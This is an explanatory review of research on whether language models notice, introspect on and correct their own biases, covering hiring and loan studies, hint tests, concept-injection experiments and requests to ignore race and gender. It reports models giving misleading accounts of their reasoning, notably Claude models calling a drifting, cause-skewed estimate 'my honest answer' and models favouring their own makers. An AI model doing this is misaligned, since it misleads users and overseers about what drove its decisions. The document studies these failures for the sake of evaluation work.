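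One of the biases concerned religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed between the two versions, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

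The pipeline found these unverbalised biases:

| Decision | Favoured applicants | Models affected (of 7) | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names or similar cues | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
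| Loans | People with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Other researchers had already found the gender and race effects in the hiring data by hand, but the preference for Spanish speakers was new. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect a bias, whether or not it is legitimate. This preference may not be a bias in the sense used here, because an employer with Spanish-speaking customers might welcome it, although the job descriptions didn't mention languages. Religion is a clearer case of bias, because a lender would normally treat it as irrelevant.

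To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain features and either hide this in its reasoning or state it. The pipeline detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the stated ones.

The 30% cut-off is harder to defend. Suppose that 60 decisions flip in favour of a group and 40 flip against it. A preference for the group can't explain the 40, and about 40 of the 60 probably had other causes too, so the bias may have changed only about 20 decisions. A model that mentioned the group in exactly those 20 would have reported its bias perfectly, but its mention rate would be 20%, so the pipeline would flag it. This problem matters less for features a model hardly ever cites, and the researchers found that mention rates tended to be either very low or very high.

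A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it influenced the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up race far more than the other models did, citing one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions it counted an applicant's background as a merit, but in loan decisions it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline treats a dismissal like this as a mention, so it would not flag System A's empty assurance about gender.

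### Planted cues, then and now

The pipeline builds on experiments in which researchers planted an obvious cue and counted how often models said they followed it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known ones. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options, just as none of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings.

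In 2025, Chen and colleagues used a much more obvious hint, adding a statement such as "the answer is C" to the question. Models usually chose that answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer models vary more in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5%. These percentages depend on how passages are classified as acknowledgements. Young reports that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage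 points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

Many recent models ignore planted hints altogether, so they have little influence to acknowledge. The old test therefore shows less about whether models have become better at noticing what biases them, and researchers have turned to subtler cues.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences. For example, a model might learn that the user was conservative and then comment on a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's politics. It appeared in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

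The researchers didn't give credit for merely mentioning the preference. They looked for a statement in the reasoning that the model would tailor its answer to it. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to do so, then:

silent tailoring = F × (1 − V)

If half the answers followed the preference and the reasoning recorded the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers would be tailored with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

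All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool than from a user message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The wording was identical in both places, so the clarity of the clue can't explain that gap. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow the gap. A high score on an older hint test may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a hiring model will mention a candidate's gender when it picks that up from an attached file.

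### Denying the influence

A model may also deny an influence that it shows. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for their most accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The researchers measured bias as:

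bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning 58% of its estimates did.

In one run, an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 decided to ignore the bet and estimated 54 million. It then lowered its estimate to 52.6 million and to 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It lowered the estimate again to 41 million and stopped at 36 million. An averaged plot for Claude Opus 4.7 shows the same drift, with estimates rising when a high number helps the good cause and falling when a low one does.

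The reasoning of Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was more explicit. It often included statements that the model should aim for a number on the good side.

Qwen's reasoning treated the donation as a reason to give a higher number, which is different from noticing a bias. Like Mr. T, who thinks gender is relevant to mathematics, Qwen may have had nothing to correct by the standard it was using, even though the user had asked for accuracy. Claude is closer to Ms. O, because it stated that it should ignore the bet and its estimates violated that standard. Claude's failure is therefore more relevant to self-correction.

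No single estimate proves a bias, because an unbiased model's estimates would also fall on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore assumed that the most candid answers were the biased ones. They counted an answer as a false denial only when there were too few candid answers to account for the bias. This assumption favors the models, but Claude models still denied much of their bias.

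### Bias in one's own favour

The same team tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They asked each model for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. The GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

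Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that the conflict had affected the estimate. A model can know that it has a conflict of interest just by knowing who made it, without noticing any effect on the estimate.

In another of the team's tests, coding agents graded written answers that one language model had produced but that were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly gave the user no sign that the labels had influenced them. Lehr and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a model's preference for itself depends on whether it can identify which model it is.

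Removing the label or the company's name gives a blinded baseline for these biases. A preference for a certain writing style is harder to blind, because the style is part of the work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between items such as products or academic papers, one pitched by a language model and the other by a person. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written pitch more often than people did. This is a preference for machine prose in general. The human choices are only a rough baseline, since people have their own tastes. Even a model that preferred its own output to better human work might just be a poor judge of quality. To find out, one could test whether it also overrates equally flawed work in other styles.

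The bias blind spot concerns what one believes about one's biases, which is different from favouring oneself. There is little direct evidence of a blind spot in models. *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (Bentley, Evans and Naughtin, 2025) compared how people and language models perceive others. Both viewed people with less education, money or social status more negatively, and the models did so significantly more. People were also less aware of the likelihood of this bias in AI than in themselves. These results don't establish that models consider themselves less biased, because they concern how models see other people.

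*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer because it gives models the questionnaire that Scopelliti's team developed for people and lowers their scores if they show a blind spot. A model that rates its own bias as low may be accurate, as a person may be, but researchers can check the rating by measuring the bias itself.

### What silence shows

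When a model doesn't mention a factor that swayed it, it may have failed to notice the factor, or it may have noticed and not said so. Betley and colleagues conclude from the giraffe estimates that Claude is either unaware that it is manipulating the number or aware and dishonest. Counting mentions doesn't distinguish these cases, so a few researchers have looked for signs of noticing elsewhere.

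Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the chain of thought with the answer that a user would normally see. Among 10,506 wrong answers that matched a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in:

- both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases
- only the reasoning in 55.4%
- only the answer in 0.5%
- neither in 11.8%

In the most extreme example, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained such words in 93% of cases, and its answers never did. Someone who read only the answers would conclude that models usually miss the hint, when more often they had mentioned it in their reasoning.

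Young's figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, and some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. A model might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. More importantly, a model that writes "the professor suggests B" has registered the professor's opinion but may not have noticed that the opinion is changing its answer. Young's count therefore shows that models often omit a cue they have registered, but it can't show how often they notice the cue's influence.

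The study by Gema and colleagues also leaves open whether models could tell that a clue had shaped a particular answer. The researchers showed 11 of their models the clues alone, and every one identified the user's preference more than 80% of the time. So the models could generally read the clues, including those that their reasoning later failed to credit.

Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed a hint invites it to agree. When Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, asked 11 models this question, almost all said yes, including many that had not mentioned the hint. But in a separate trial, models told to check for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Because models can report hints that aren't there, their later admissions are weak evidence that they noticed the real ones.

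A model's activations can contain information about a hint that is absent from its written reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied three small models and kept only the cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They trained probes to identify the hinted answer from the activations at the end of the reasoning. For two of the models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time.

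However, the probes could also recover the hint when the model had not followed it, so recovering the hint does not show that it influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained other probes to predict whether the hint would change the model's answer. These did about as well before the model had written any reasoning as a separate language model that read the whole chain of thought, and they did better than it at the end of the reasoning. The activations evidently carry information about the hint's influence that the reasoning leaves out. But extracting that information took a probe trained on thousands of examples with known outcomes, and the model itself may be unable to put it into words.

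## Whether models have access to their own internal states

Even a probe that recovers a lot from a model's activations informs only an outside observer. If the model could use its activations to describe its own states, it would have privileged access to them, and its reports of bias could be better than an outsider's guesses.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

One way to look for privileged access is to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to answer the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. A hiring model with this ability would be better than a second model trained on its scores at predicting whether it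 would give a certain file more than 65.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model could predict its own answer by silently working it out and then describing the result. This access is privileged because an outsider can't do the same. But the model would only be running its usual computation early, and it might gain no information about why it reached that answer. For example, a hiring model could predict that it will score a candidate 70 without detecting that gender contributed 6 of the points.

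In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models on their knowledge of language and found that a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what similarity would explain. The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey summarises their argument in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writing that models predict other models better the more alike the two are, and that every model is most like itself. This finding is compatible with the Binder team's result, because Binder's team trained their models to predict themselves, and that training may have created an ability that models don't otherwise have.

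Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without such training. They asked models to predict, for instance, the fifth word of their reply to a prompt, or the option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. The models had to make these predictions without a chain of thought. They generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

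This is weaker evidence than Binder's, because the other models had not learned from examples of the behaviour they were predicting, and Song's point about similarity fully applies. Naphade and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 had to respond to a dilemma instantly, its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to that later choice than its instant choice was. When they looked for the cause in another model, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text. Copying this wider pattern into an ordinary run reproduced about 24% of the change in its answer. They suggest that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, which would explain the better predictions without the model observing itself.

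### Planting a concept

Lindsey avoided the problem of similarity by altering the activations themselves, so that there was something to report that nobody could learn from the conversation. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and his method, *concept injection*, adds a pattern at one of them. For the concept of bread, it works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
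2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract the average of their activations from those for bread. What remains is a pattern that represents bread in particular.
3. Start a new conversation. Explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. While the model reads this question and answers it, add the pattern to its activations:

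new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

On control trials the researcher skips the last step.

Lindsey counts a description of an internal state as *introspective awareness* only if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network and not through text that the model has already written.
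- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before or while it reports it.

The internality criterion excludes a program that scores each file with and without gender and reports the gap, since anyone could read the two scores and do the same. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes a true answer that a model gives without having noticed its internal state. Suppose someone stimulates the part of a network that makes it say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and picks "love" as the next word because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore asks whether there is an injected thought at all, because being pushed toward a particular word does not by itself make a model answer "yes". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

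Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best. They succeeded in about 20% of trials when he added the pattern at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the layers. A trial counted as a success if the model claimed a detection before mentioning the concept and then named the right one. None of Anthropic's released models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. A claimed detection from one of these models is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

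In one failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting any thought but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could turn the whole reply to the injected concept, as when a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. Similarly, an employer who asks a hiring model for a score doesn't normally warn it that something may be interfering with its judgement.

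In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident. But if he added the pattern for bread to its activations before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a different word's pattern, or adding the right pattern after the inserted word, didn't have this effect. So the model seems to check what it wrote against a record of what it was about to write, which someone reading the conversation couldn't do.

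This is some of the best evidence that models use privileged information, though Lindsey could mislead the model by falsifying the record. The invented reasons resemble those in the choice blindness experiments, in which people gave reasons for preferring a jam they had not chosen. The model's access to its intention seems to be separate from its account of the reasons for that intention, and experiments support only the access.

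### Repeating the experiment in open models

Outsiders can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, so other researchers study models that anyone can download. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the task harder for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by removing the injected pattern before they asked about it. The model could detect the injection only from computations it had stored while reading the start of the conversation.

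At first the model seemed not to notice injections, giving "yes" a probability of 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might reach its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. These figures are probabilities for the model's next word, not measures of how often it answered "yes".

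The explanation that the model could introspect all along and only needed to be told so may be too simple. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient. They measured accuracy by averaging the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%. On the vaguer question, the model reached 68% with no document and 84% with a document of meaningless filler. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy on the original question, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

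The team also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had stopped there. Around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. According to Pearson-Vogel's summary, Uzay Macar and colleagues found a possible cause in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Some of its internal features produce "no" by default, and evidence of an injection has to suppress them. Removing the features associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

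A model's denials and admissions may both be partly habits of speech. This matters for bias because a hiring model that doesn't mention gender may have information about gender's influence that its training has taught it not to report.

#### Detecting without identifying

If models do detect injections, it is unclear how much information they have about them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. The models gave no false alarms in a few dozen control trials, but each named the injected concept at most 14% of the time at any layer.

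The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both. The guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things. A model that could detect the injected concept even faintly should at least have guessed related concepts, such as "sea" for "ocean".

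Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then make up an answer. Two more experiments support this. When they stopped the injection just before the model began to reply, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in the middle or later layers. This suggests that many of the correct names came from the injection continuing to push the model towards the word during the reply. Correct names also appeared later in the replies than wrong ones, as if the model quickly guessed "apple" unless the injection was strong enough to prevent it.

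Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people give a plausible cause when they don't know the real one. A hiring model of this kind might detect that something was wrong with its judgement and attribute the problem to gender because people mention gender bias most often. Its answer would be correct whenever gender happened to be the cause.

Pearson-Vogel's results are harder to reconcile with this account. Pearson-Vogel's team gave their 32-billion-parameter model a list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. The model's late layers indicated the right answer 99.9% of the time when it was "programming" and 89% of the time when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist in the network without the model recognising it as an injected thought,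 and Pearson-Vogel's team accept that their method can't rule this out.

The detections also need some caution because injections clearly made Qwen3-235B agree with false claims. At many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one of its own. Even at a layer where it reported its own injections more often, injections made it claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent answers at that layer, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injections, so it still seems to detect some injections after allowing for this tendency to agree.

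#### Locating an injection

In small models, a tendency to answer "yes" after an injection may fully explain the apparent ability to detect it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was 97.3% accurate when asked whether it had detected an injection. They then asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections pushed its answers to these questions towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount as its answers to the detection question, with a correlation of 0.999 across layers and injection strengths.

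Hahami and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which a bias towards "yes" doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each sentence was the target in turn, so the model couldn't work out the answer from wording or position. The model could do this only when the concept was injected in the early layers.

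This is clear evidence that the model had information no reader of the text could have. It is less clear that the model knew what it was reporting. Hahami's team found that the attention mechanism immediately focuses on the altered sentence, much as it might on an unexpected word. A useful further check would be to ask the model an unrelated question whose answer is a sentence number. If it still named the altered sentence, that would suggest the sentence was attracting its answers regardless of the question.

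### The case for stricter conditions

Results like these led Singh and colleagues to propose two conditions that any test of introspection must meet. The first is *privileged access*, which means the model must not be able to succeed by using clues in its input. The other is *second-order computation*, which means the report must come from a representation of the model's state and not just from the state itself.

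#### Privileged access

They applied the first condition to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025). Ji-An's team recorded a model's activations as it read sentences about good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loved or hated her. They reduced each sentence's activations to a single number and labelled the sentence by whether that number was high or low. Then they showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

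But activations reflect what a sentence says, so the model might have guessed the labels from the sentences. Singh's team tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe that produced the number. The new number still came from the model's activations, but it no longer had anything to do with morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

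In another version of the task, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. Singh's team trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed them. The classifier had no information about how the model handled the sentence, yet it matched or beat the model at predicting the labels. They found the same thing in a study of how models resolve conflicts between what they have learned and the information in a prompt.

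A hiring model's report of gender bias would fail this condition too if such a classifier could predict the bias from the file.

#### Telling tampering from an altered prompt

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh objects that a model could pass by detecting that its state is unusual, without any sensitivity to tampering as such. In Lindsey's trials, unusual states and tampering always occurred together. Singh's team separated them by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and should bring it up constantly.

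When the only choices were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B called 48.5% of these prompt-only trials injections, compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the trials where nothing had happened. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
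|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote the obsession into the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model usually detected something unusual but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to the injection. Singh's team conclude that success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two causes.

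The figures allow a slightly more generous reading. Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers partly distinguished the two. Its worst failures concerned the prompt rather than its internal states. It reported that nothing had happened in 55% of the trials in which the prompt openly told it to be obsessed with something. Since it missed even these explicit instructions, it may be bad at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection.

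#### Second-order computation

Singh's team acknowledge that even a perfect score on the three-way test would not satisfy the second condition. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The alteration would cause the rule's reports, which could be accurate, but the rule wouldn't represent the activations *as* the system's own state. Behaviour alone can't distinguish such a rule from real monitoring, so they also want evidence about the mechanism.

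This is a high standard, and someone interested only in bias might question the need for it, since a rule that printed "gender has raised this score" exactly when gender had done so would be very useful. One suggestion from Singh's team makes the condition more practical. They say the evidence would be stronger if other processes in the model used the signal as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer or control what the model does. In a hiring model, a signal that produced an admission of bias but left the score at 70 would look like the simple rule, while one that also led the model to reconsider the score would be closer to monitoring.

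### Controlling internal states

Self-correction requires some control over one's states as well as knowledge of them. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The pattern for the word in their activations was stronger when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, though in the second case it was often still above its normal level. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling them to.

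Models can adjust their activations on request to some extent, but the request named the target. A model told to think about aquariums may represent them more strongly simply because the instruction makes the word more relevant. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested models without naming the target. Its design comes from experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by making a circle on a screen grow, without knowing what the circle measures.

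The model had to write the same neutral sentence on each of 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score to maximise. A probe calculated the score from the activations, for example by estimating the probability p that the sentence was positive in tone:

score = 100 × p, rounded down

Under a second rule, the score was 100 minus this number, which rewarded a negative state, and under a third it was random. The sentence never changed and nobody explained the score, so the model could not infer from the text what to do. If the model could control the relevant state, that state should have drifted in opposite directions under the first two rules.

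In Aoki and colleagues' sentiment task, the reward mostly made no difference to the four models' activations, which became more positive under all three rules, including the random one. Some comparisons showed a statistically significant effect of the reward, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models and types of sentence.

The result supports Singh's suspicion of earlier claims, including Ji-An's claim that models can control their activations. It doesn't rule out control in general. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the models had to work out what the score measured within one conversation, and the probes that produced the scores were right only 73.1% of the time on average. Correcting a gender bias would be easier in one way, because the model would know which factor to reduce.

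### A general loss of confidence

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that reports tests of 14 open models from five families, offers a simpler explanation of the detections. It proposes that injections make models less sure of everything. A model normally gives a confident "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. If an injection weakens that confidence, "yes" becomes more likely even though the model has detected nothing.

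Lindsey had checked for something like this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and it didn't say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes". The post measures the *log-odds* of "yes", the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose that an injection adds 3 to the log-odds. If they start at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. If they start at −1, it rises from 27% to 88%. The same injection can therefore have no visible effect on "Is the Earth flat?" but look like a detection on a question about which the model was less certain.

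Averaged over the 14 models, injections moved the detection question towards "yes" by almost exactly as much as the factual ones, with a difference of 0.013 on the log-odds scale. Across individual models, that difference ranged from +4.14 for one small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The models' initial answers predicted the shifts better. Questions with a confident "no" moved towards "yes", and questions with a confident "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, tended to move towards "no".

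In another test, the prompt named a particular concept. For example, a model might be asked whether it had detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was masquerades. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the named concept matched the injected one. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection does not depend on content.

*Introspection or entropy?* makes a good case that many "yes" answers from open models involve no introspection. But a general loss of confidence can't explain how Hahami's model picked out the altered sentence from ten, or why Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word only when the matching pattern came first. The post also doesn't test the Claude models, which gave Lindsey his strongest results. Together, the experiments support at most the conclusion that some models carry usable information about disturbances to their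 own processing, and that their descriptions of those disturbances are mostly unreliable.

### From planted concepts to biases

Detecting a planted concept is also easier, in one respect, than noticing a bias. An injection puts the model in an unusual state, and several of these experiments suggest that models detect this unusualness. A bias learned in training is part of the model's normal processing. When a hiring model reads a woman's application and gives it 6 extra points, its activations are the ones it always has for such an application, so a mechanism that detects unusual states would not respond to them.

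To notice a gender bias in its scoring, the model would have to detect that its representation of the candidate's gender affected the score. Detecting that the concept of gender was active would not be enough, because the model has to represent the candidate's gender to write "she" and "her" correctly. None of the injection experiments tests whether a model can report how one of its states affected a judgement.

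A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer, and Singh's team describe it as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between pairs of things, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's choices depended on five attributes, which the researchers weighted randomly between −100 and 100. The models saw examples of the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked them to report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

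Researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned preference weights, then asked them to report those weights. The models' reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The models could not have worked out random weights from common sense, and models without the training did no better than chance. Further training in accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75 on kinds of choice that this training had not covered. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not given the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

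A bias is much like one of these weights, because it is the influence of one attribute, such as gender, on a decision. So models can apparently learn something about their own biases that they could not have guessed, and can learn to report it better. But this knowledge may still be only about their general habits. Singh and colleagues note that training could have stored a description of the model's preferences alongside the preferences, and the model could be looking up that description without monitoring any particular decision.

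That would be of some use for correction, but limited. A hiring model that had information only about how much it usually favoured women could do no better than System C, which deducts the same amount every time.

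## Whether models can correct a bias once it is pointed out

An employer who finds that a hiring model favours one gender can tell it to ignore gender, but when Hoffstedde's team did this, the scores barely changed. Christian and Mazor tried several such requests and checked, decision by decision, whether each one brought the model closer to its blinded baseline.

### Requests to disregard race and gender

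Their 65 decisions, in eight versions each, make 520 prompts. The versions of a decision differ only in race, gender and the grammar that goes with them, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from those details. The researchers gave the prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" in *logits*, here meaning the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A shift of 1.34 logits towards "yes" raises the probability of that answer from 50% to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 raises it from 50% to 99.6%.

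The models' answers differed from their blinded answers by these amounts, on average:

| What the researchers asked | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a version with these details removed | 3.81 | 7.25 |

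By this measure, every request made things worse, and asking the models to imagine not knowing had the worst effect. For the last row, the researchers presented the redacted version as the model's own rewrite and told the model to consider only that version. The original stayed in the conversation, and the answers were still far from the baseline.

The requests did reduce the differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people after each of the three simpler requests, but with the redacted version neither showed a significant effect of race or gender. Group differences can shrink while the distance from the baseline grows. For example, a hiring model might have a blinded baseline of 64 for a candidate but give 80 after a plea for fairness, whether the file describes a man or a woman. It would then treat the genders alike, but its score would be 16 points higher than if it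 didn't know the candidate's gender.

Some of the extra distance may come from the added wording of the request rather than from race or gender. The request to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to say "yes" than they were when blinded. Adding the same request to the blinded prompts would show how much the wording contributes. The figures show that neither model could work out what it would have said without knowing race or gender, but not that the models became several times more prejudiced, because logits magnify changes between confident answers.

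Earlier research on *moral self-correction*, which means getting a model to behave better by asking it to, had slightly more encouraging results. According to Christian and Mazor's summary, telling models to avoid bias helped some of them somewhat, but often also made them less sensitive to relevant information.

The same team studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning up after cooking, and gave the model both people's accounts each time, changing only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side". Qwen's support for a position was 16.1 logits higher when it was the user's, and GPT-4.1's was 9.3 logits higher. No request brought Qwen's figure below 11. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it favoured the *other* person by 5.9 logits, overshooting as System B did.

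### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for asking a fresh copy of the model the same question with the gender left out.

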